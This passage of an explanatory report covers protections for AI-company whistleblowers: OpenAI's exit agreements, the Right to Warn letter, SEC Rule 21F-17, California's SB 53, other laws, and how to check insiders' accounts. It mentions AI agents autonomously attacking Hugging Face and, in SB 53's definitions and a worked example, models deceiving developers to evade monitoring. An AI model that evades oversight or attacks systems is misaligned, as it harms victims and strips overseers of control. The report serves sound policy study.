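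The memo also left the original confidentiality agreements in place. Kokotajlo had signed one when he joined and said he was "still not completely free to speak". Saunders had signed the exit agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. He told TIME in June that OpenAI had said it didn't intend to enforce that agreement, but that he might still lose access to equity worth millions by giving the interview. Later that month CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in tender offers on equal terms, which removed much of that risk.

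### The Right to Warn letter

The publicity brought together 13 people, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. On June 4 the group published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. They made four requests of AI companies, and Saunders explained what kind of information he thought each would allow people to disclose.

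1. Companies should not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity. This would free opinions and public information.
2. Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff could use it to share confidential information, including trade secrets that bear on the concern.
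3. Companies should let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets. For example, staff could describe internal discussions that reveal nothing about how a model works.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Until an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should remain free to go to the public.

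Advocacy groups and journalists would gain most from the third request, because it would let a former employee tell them that staff had skipped a test. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous hotline the company had opened in April.

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His concern was reasonable, because people who expect leaks may write less down, which would also leave auditors less evidence. But his objection depends on managers acting on the warnings they receive in confidence. The signatories wanted another route for warnings that managers don't act on.

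The signatories offered few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article about the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. The signatories may also have had little more to report, and a reader couldn't tell which explanation was right.

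### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint to the SEC

US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains. The SEC can penalise a company for contract wording that discourages such reports, even if the wording never silenced anyone. It has also applied the rule to private companies, so OpenAI's private ownership was no defence.

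In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements, according to a letter described in Shah's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive whistleblower rewards created by Congress, according to a summary by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement and to make the company notify past and current employees of the violations.

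Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint within weeks, writing to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). The SEC had taken no public action when AIWI last reviewed the case in 2026. It keeps whistleblower submissions confidential, so it could have investigated and closed the matter without announcing it.

A fine would probably have mattered little to OpenAI. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with clients, but penalties have since fallen. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000, or $1,000 for each of the 148 former staff who had signed its agreements. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for 500 agreements, when investors valued it at around $80 billion. An order to notify former employees would have been more useful to outside challengers, because people who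 wrongly believe that a contract forbids them to speak don't call regulators.

Press coverage got results much faster than the SEC complaint. OpenAI dropped the main terms six days after Piper's first story, while the complaint has produced no public result in more than two years. The complaint did keep legislators' attention on the issue while they drafted new whistleblower protections.

### Anthropic's clauses

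In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

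McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee disputed this description and said that Anthropic had since released him from a non-disparagement agreement that he'd had to keep secret. Anthropic had therefore also required secrecy about at least one agreement, though its former staff had less money at stake.

Anthropic has since written a narrower promise into its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the July 2026 version, it commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people, including former employees, from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it does offer such a clause, the person may still disclose that the clause exists. This commitment allows a former employee to criticise Anthropic's safety practices in public, but it doesn't release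 them from confidentiality. Anthropic can also revise the policy, so a release in the former employee's own contract would be safer.

### What developers' policies allow in 2026

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out what staff may report and to whom, first appeared in October 2024. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the January 2026 revision as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. In that revision, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they may always report to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, without notifying the company. It also lists a failure to follow its own Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern.

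The policy offers much less to someone who wants to speak to the press. OpenAI classes media leaks as misconduct, and treats removing documents from its computer systems as theft unless the law protects the removal. When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The anonymous hotline also falls short of what the Right to Warn signatories requested, because OpenAI's compliance team runs it.

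OpenAI's general definition of "personnel" covers employees, interns, contractors and others providing services, but doesn't mention people who have left. An appendix for the European Union covers former employees where EU law requires it. It also says the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. A former employee in San Francisco can't assume that the same exceptions apply to them.

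AIWI's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and finds that only OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy. None of the six publishes what happened to the reports it received. Anthropic has released its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but AIWI notes that unpublished policies cover other misconduct. In a survey published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had an unpublished policy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

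The same institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has scored companies on whether they state that their agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. According to AIWI, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores reflect what companies have said in public, so they don't prove how harsh a company's contracts are or whether it keeps its word.

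AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers and found that a large share didn't know of, or didn't understand, their company's internal reporting systems. One person said that it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

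### The trade secret immunity

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives a person immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, and one that doesn't can't collect double damages or legal fees from that employee.

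The immunity has several gaps. It covers trade secret claims but doesn't mention breach of contract, so a company might still sue over confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision. The officials it lists are American, so a briefing to the UK's AI Security Institute would probably fall outside it. The Act also doesn't excuse breaking into files to get the information.

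A former employee who qualifies for the immunity may still have to prove it in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish his defence. A former AI researcher could face months of litigation before winning.

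Neither this immunity nor Rule 21F-17 covers a technical briefing to an advocacy group. The group is not a government official, and the SEC rule protects only communication with the SEC's own staff. Briefing the group's lawyer to help a public campaign would hardly be confidential or solely for reporting a violation, even though the Act does not limit "an attorney" to the researcher's own. The group might have a better argument if it only passed the information to a regulator, since the Act allows disclosure to officials "directly or indirectly", but relying on that would be risky. The group could also face a trade secret claim if it accepted information that it knew the researcher had a duty to keep secret.

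Former employees can still help such groups a good deal. Confidentiality agreements don't normally stop people from using their general skills, so a former evaluator can explain how a type of test works or point out what is missing from a published report. Steven Adler's analyses of ChatGPT relied mainly on this kind of expertise.

### An example: one score, one name and one missing test

Suppose a researcher left a California developer in mid-2026 with an ordinary nondisclosure agreement and no non-disparagement clause. They know the name of an internal cyberattack test and a model's unpublished score on it. They also know that the company never tested whether the model could evade human monitoring, although its published safety framework had promised that test before release.

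| Information | Journalist | US regulator, in confidence | Researcher's own lawyer, in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished score | Probably breaches the contract and may reveal a trade secret | Immune from trade secret claims if it helps report a suspected violation | Usually safe when seeking advice about a report |
| Name of the internal test | Breaches a broad contract unless the name is already public | Usually low risk if it helps the regulator find the record | Usually safe |
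| Promised test never run | Probably breaches the contract, with a weaker trade secret claim | The strongest subject for a report | Usually safe, and the best place to start |

The score is the riskiest to reveal. A competitor might learn from it how far the developer had progressed, so the company could plausibly argue that the score has economic value. A competitor would learn little from the name alone, but a journalist or regulator could use it to request a specific record. A contract that covers all nonpublic information would still cover the name.

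The missing test matters most to the public and is probably the hardest for the company to defend as a trade secret. The company might argue that disclosure would reveal its testing priorities to rivals, but it has already publicly promised to run the test. The researcher could reply that secrecy protects the company only from embarrassment. A court might accept this and still find that the researcher broke their contract by telling a journalist. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality terms that conceal wrongdoing, but they decide case by case and have rarely had to consider AI safety tests.

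A regulator is a safer recipient because the missing test may also violate the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they comply with it. The researcher could report the missing test to the state attorney general and include the score only if it helps show the violation. The SEC would also be suitable if the company had told investors that it completed every promised test. Anti-retaliation statutes might add protection, depending on the researcher's former job and the danger involved.

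The researcher should consult a lawyer, ideally before contacting anyone else. The lawyer can read the contracts, check whether any unsold equity is at risk and decide how much detail a report needs. The researcher should describe what they remember and not look for files, since copying documents could give the company a separate claim.

The researcher can still speak to the journalist about what is already public. They could point out that the company promised a monitoring-evasion test in its framework but reported no result in its system card, and explain why the omission matters. If the researcher also suggests asking whether the company ever ran the test, the company might argue that the researcher indirectly disclosed the answer. A journalist who compares the two documents without the researcher's help can ask the same question without exposing anyone, although the company doesn't have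 to reply.

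## Which disclosures whistleblower laws protect

Whether a whistleblower law protects a disclosure depends on who is speaking, what they are reporting, whom they tell, and how good their grounds are for believing it. Failing any one of these conditions is enough to lose the protection. For example, a law that covers only reports of illegal conduct does not protect an engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no law, even if the evidence is solid.

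Whistleblower laws mostly limit what an employer can do to someone who discloses information. A disclosure outside their scope isn't necessarily unlawful, but the company can fire the person for it, or sue them for breach of contract, without violating the whistleblower statute.

### California's general rule

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California law matters most. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate that their employer has broken a law or regulation. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" this, so someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

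LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, identifies two gaps in this rule. The rule doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety evaluations for AI developers, or reports about conduct that is dangerous but lawful. OpenAI probably broke no statute when it refused computing power to its Superalignment team or gave staff nine days to test GPT-4o. An employee who reported either decision to the state attorney general in 2024 would probably have had no protection under section 1102.5.

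### What SB 53 added

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, created new legal duties for AI developers, and any employee can report a breach under section 1102.5. The rules on safety frameworks and misleading statements apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The ban on misleading statements also covers what these companies say about catastrophic risks from their models. LawAI points out that, for the first time, the law protects employees who correct a developer's claims about its own framework, but only if they go to the government.

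Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes the company missed the deadline can report the failure and, in doing so, describe the incident.

The weakness of this approach is that protection depends partly on what the company promised. A researcher can report a skipped test as a violation if the company's framework requires it, but researchers at a competitor whose framework never mentioned the test may have no violation to report. Employees may also not know whether their company is large enough for the law to apply. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others may have qualified since, but developers seldom publish how much computing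 power they used.

### Reporting a catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", defined in section 1107 of the Labor Code (as published by FindLaw) as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

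LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read the definition of a covered employee more narrowly. A security engineer who guards model weights has a good argument for being covered, much stronger than that of someone in finance who knows how much computing power each safety team received. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting coverage to people responsible for these risks, since they are well placed to judge them. But other staff can also notice dangers, and the law gives them less reason to report them.

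A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Even a large cyberattack doesn't count under the second if a person directs it. A chatbot that gradually harmed thousands of users in separate conversations wouldn't count either, because there would be no single incident.

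The attack on Hugging Face shows how high this threshold is. OpenAI's agents carried out the kind of autonomous cyberattack that the definition describes. But to be protected, an employee who had foreseen it and warned the attorney general would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the harm could reach 50 people or $1 billion. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't estimate such numbers, and it is probably right, because even specialists are uncertain about what new models will do.

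A covered employee can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1107.1 lets employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Journalists, advocacy groups and independent evaluators are not on the list, even if the danger is imminent.

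The same section forbids developers from making or enforcing contracts or policies that prevent covered employees from making these reports. So a nondisclosure agreement can't stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it can stop them from telling a reporter. Developers must inform covered employees of their rights, with workplace notices or in writing every year.

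### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accused of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a board to say later that it never heard about a problem. A former insider who used the process could tell an investigator roughly when the directors should have received the report.

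LawAI praises these features but finds some gaps. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no remedy under the section. The law also doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the person. On a safety team of ten, a manager might guess who wrote a detailed report.

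An employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can award legal fees, and it can order temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. When deciding on that relief, the judge must consider whether the retaliation might deter other employees from speaking up.

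The shift in the burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Someone in her position would benefit greatly if the company had to prove its reason, but SB 53 would require this only if her objections concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Worries about a lawful product might involve neither.

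According to LawAI, California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A large developer is likely to worry more about a lawsuit from the employee.

### Whether California covers people who have left

California's statutes don't clearly protect someone who first reports a problem after leaving a company. Section 1107 refers to "an employee" without mentioning former ones, and section 1102.5 also focuses on employees. Someone the company fired for reporting a problem can still sue, because the report and the retaliation both happened while they worked there. Section 1102.5 also forbids a new employer from retaliating against someone for a protected report they made in a previous job.

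A former employee might get more help from the ban on restrictive contracts. Suppose that on their last day, a safety researcher signs an exit agreement that forbids them to contact the attorney general. They were still a covered employee at the time, so they could argue that the term was unlawful from the start. This argument seems sound but is largely untested. The former employee can write to the attorney general either way, and the trade secret immunity may help if the report concerns a suspected violation. But they have no clear right to sue if the company retaliates, for example by excluding them from a share sale.

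### Danger that breaks no law

The Right to Warn signatories pointed out in 2024 that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct. SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule is meant to solve this problem. *The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, contrasts AI workers with those in nuclear energy and aviation, who have clear statutory protections for reporting dangers.

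Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an OpenAI employee had predicted the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected the warning. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Private-sector protections are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

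The federal standard is easier to meet than SB 53's because it doesn't require a minimum number of victims, but it still excludes vague fears. In a case about the former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and what form it would take. A researcher who reports that a particular model helped testers plan a biological attack has a reasonable chance of meeting this standard, but one who warns that superintelligence may kill everyone within ten years probably doesn't, even if the warning turns out to be right.

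New York already applies a similar test to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and a danger to one person can be enough. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. New York's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no separate whistleblower section, so most of the protection will come from section 740.

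Since January 2025, Illinois has had a rule comparable to New York's, though Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees who report to a government agency or a supervisor what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger. Unlike New York's law, it excludes genuine independent contractors. Employees can use it even if their employer is too small for Illinois's frontier safety law to apply.

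### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend whistleblower protection nationwide to AI workers who report dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It expressly covers former employees and contractors as well as current ones. They would be protected if they reasonably believed they were reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security failure that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or an employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

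Protected disclosures would include those made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, managers, and any member or committee of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first.

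Double back pay does little for someone who left voluntarily and has a new job. The bill also forbids discrimination in a former worker's "post-employment" terms, which might cover blocking them from selling shares. But *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by AIWI, recommends that Congress mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

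Gitau and colleagues support the bill but mainly criticize the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, a whistleblower might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. An employer could then point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a new review, and argue that the report was never protected. This is a serious flaw because an employee outside the safety team may know about a danger without knowing what managers did about it. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which would bring the bill closer to the rule for government employees.

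They identify other gaps too. The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, so a breach of SB 53 would count only if it also involved a federal violation or a substantial danger. It doesn't protect public disclosure, even as a last resort. It also leaves out many independent evaluators, because their organisations may have an agreement with the developer without being employed or paid by it. An evaluator who found that a company had reported only its favourable results might be unprotected.

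The bill has not become law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, twenty-two groups wrote in support of it to the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December.

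Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley also tried to pass his bill more quickly by seeking unanimous consent in late September. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's AI bill this way earlier that month. Kennedy's bill would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism, and Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first. Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, since Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on November 5.

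The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers, but the bill has had sponsors from both parties from the start, so someone may well reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken the state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the bill's authors is now reworking it to displace only state laws that are less strict. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so Californian employees could still report breaches of the new rules. The bill's final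 wording would determine whether SB 53's separate protection for reporting catastrophic risks survived.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, and it also forbids retaliation against a whistleblower's colleagues or relatives. LawAI considers this last protection important for the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. To be protected, whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it.

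The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before that, someone reporting a problem with an AI model had to connect it to another area the directive covered, such as product safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, so an employee might be able to report a skipped safety test as a breach. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted channel for such reports in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions.

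The EU directive generally does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of EU rules, although it does cover reports of conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. However, developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, even if nobody has broken the law.

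The directive also protects some public disclosures. A person can go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or that the authorities are unlikely to act or might expose them to retaliation. A disclosure that meets these conditions doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement. But the directive takes effect through national laws, which mainly help people who work in Europe. An American court is unlikely to apply it to a Californian who uses the AI Office's channel.

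Since 1999, Britain has protected workers who report dangers, even when no law is being broken. Its Employment Rights Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest. The Act covers many contractors, and courts have extended it to retaliation against former workers. Any contract term that prevents a protected disclosure is void. These rules apply to many of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

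British law sets stricter conditions for protecting a disclosure the further the recipient is from the employer. The conditions are easiest to meet when a worker tells a manager. Reporting to an outside body is simplest if the government has "prescribed" it for that subject, as it has the Information Commissioner for data protection. The AI Security Institute was not a prescribed body in 2025, although it knows more about frontier models than the prescribed bodies do. Workers can tell the press in limited circumstances, such as after raising the matter with their employer, but generally not in return for payment. In April 2026 Britain added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers can report, but this did not affect reports about AI safety.

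### Three people who want to speak

Legal protection for people who disclose that an AI company skipped a test would depend heavily on where they worked. This applies to a safety researcher who tells the attorney general, or the equivalent authority elsewhere, a contractor who tells an independent evaluator, and a former employee who tells a newspaper.

| Law | Researcher to the authorities | Contractor to an evaluator | Former employee to the press |
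|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the framework required the test; otherwise only for a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if skipping it was illegal or created a substantial and specific danger | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes, on similar grounds | No | No |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Yes, if the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, if skipping it breached the AI Act | Usually no | Yes, if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent |
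| United Kingdom | Yes, if it endangered someone and the authority is a suitable one | Possibly | Possibly, if unpaid and reasonable |

The researcher in California should begin with the passage in the framework that promised the test, because section 1102.5 then applies whatever their job title. A covered employee who can also explain why omitting the test created a catastrophic risk has a second ground for protection. Under the federal bill, it could matter which authority receives the disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state attorneys general to the permitted recipients, which suggests that the current wording may not clearly include them.

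No American law protects the contractor for reporting to the evaluator. New York and the federal bill would protect them if they told a regulator instead, but California would do so only if a court decided that they were really an employee. California passed laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but certification doesn't make an evaluator a government agency. The contractor would have a better case in Britain if the developer had authorised its workers to raise concerns with the evaluator, because the law there treats such a report like one to the employer.

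The former employee has the least protection in the United States, and reporting to the attorney general first wouldn't protect a later interview. Government employees have broader rights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights, because no statute prohibited the disclosure. Nobody has proposed that rule in the current federal bill, so a former OpenAI researcher who described the skipped test to a newspaper would still have to rely on the terms of their contract.

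## Checking a former employee's account

A former employee who is free to speak may still be wrong. They may have misunderstood a meeting, repeated a colleague's guess or mixed up two launches. A challenger can start by asking how the person knows, whether their role and dates of employment fit the account, and how specific they can be. The challenger can then check the account against documents, other witnesses and, where possible, tests on a public model. They can leave the company's reply and the speaker's own interests until last, although many people start with them.

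One disputed event shows how each check works and how it can fail. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the body responsible for reviewing the model had reviewed it.

### The test in India

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the first public account of the India test in June 2024, in a New York Times story that NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users.

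Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The outlet says Microsoft did so after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, but doesn't quote the confirmation. As the outlet describes it, the confirmation covers which model Microsoft used, but not whether the board had approved the test.

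In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. She also said that the model itself posed no great risk.

### First-hand or hearsay

It helps to ask a former employee how they know each part of their account. Kokotajlo's story had at least three parts: Microsoft ran a test in India, the test used GPT-4, and the board had not approved it. He attributed the claim about GPT-4 to what other employees believed, and said that someone had told him about the lack of board approval. The newspaper made clear that these two claims, which made the story serious, were both hearsay.

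When Platformer summarised the story on the day it appeared, it attached the words "some employees believed" to the claim that Microsoft had released the model without proper testing. In the original, those words were about which model Bing was using, and the complaint was about missing approval. A team can test a model thoroughly and still launch it without approval, so someone who had read only the summary might have checked whether the model was tested instead of whether its launch was approved.

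Whether a former employee saw something first-hand is an imperfect test of their account, because hearsay is often right. Kokotajlo's second-hand information about the model was more accurate than the official denial. First-hand accounts can also mislead. Someone who attended every meeting of a review board and never heard India mentioned knows only that nobody raised it there. It makes more sense to treat hearsay as a lead and ask the former employee who told them and whether that person would talk.

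### Role, dates and detail

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress. He probably had colleagues who followed safety procedures closely, but his job would not normally have involved approving launches. He was at the company in the year of the test, but a challenger would want to know whether he arrived before it began.

Campbell's position in 2022 matters for the same reason. Piedmont Exedra's report on her testimony describes her work in 2024 on a team that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Her knowledge of that team's work is weak evidence of how she learned of a test two years earlier. An oath makes lying riskier, but a sworn witness can still be mistaken about something a colleague told them.

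Checking dates can catch errors, but an error doesn't necessarily discredit the whole account. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband its Superalignment team, but OpenAI had already done so that May. Campbell may have conflated two events, or the reporter may have compressed her answer. The error has no obvious bearing on what she knew about India. Job titles are also an imperfect guide to what someone knew, since people read internal messages and hear about incidents well outside their own work.

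Kokotajlo's account was specific enough for Microsoft to contradict, because he named a country, a product, a year and a review body. He did not say what day the test started, how many people used the chatbot or who at Microsoft approved it. More detail would have helped only if someone else could check it, since a dishonest speaker can invent details such as the colour of the meeting room. An honest speaker may also leave out a name to protect a colleague or comply with a confidentiality agreement.

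### Documents

Knowing the day GPT-4 first answered a Bing user in India and the day the board approved its use there would settle most of the dispute. Microsoft's deployment logs should contain the first date, and the board's minutes or approval messages should contain the second. Neither date is public, but several published statements come close to giving them, which makes those statements useful but also confusing.

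In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the joint board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. This suggests that the review requirement existed by the time of the India test. Shaw later said that a "predecessor" of the board had reviewed GPT-4, which seems inconsistent with Microsoft's account, although the board may have taken its final form later. Microsoft didn't say when the GPT-4 review took place, so it could have come after the India test.

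Another statement concerns when Bing began using GPT-4. In March 2023, Microsoft announced that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for the past five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft was referring to the new Bing preview, and it neither mentioned nor ruled out an earlier trial in another country. The announcement therefore doesn't establish when Microsoft first let the public use GPT-4, although a reader could easily take it that way.

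Internal messages are often better evidence than public statements because people wrote them before the dispute began. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which OpenAI employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. Emails like these can show what staff thought and told someone at the time, but not whether the monitoring was inadequate. To show that managers ignored the warning, a challenger would also need the replies, or evidence that there were none.

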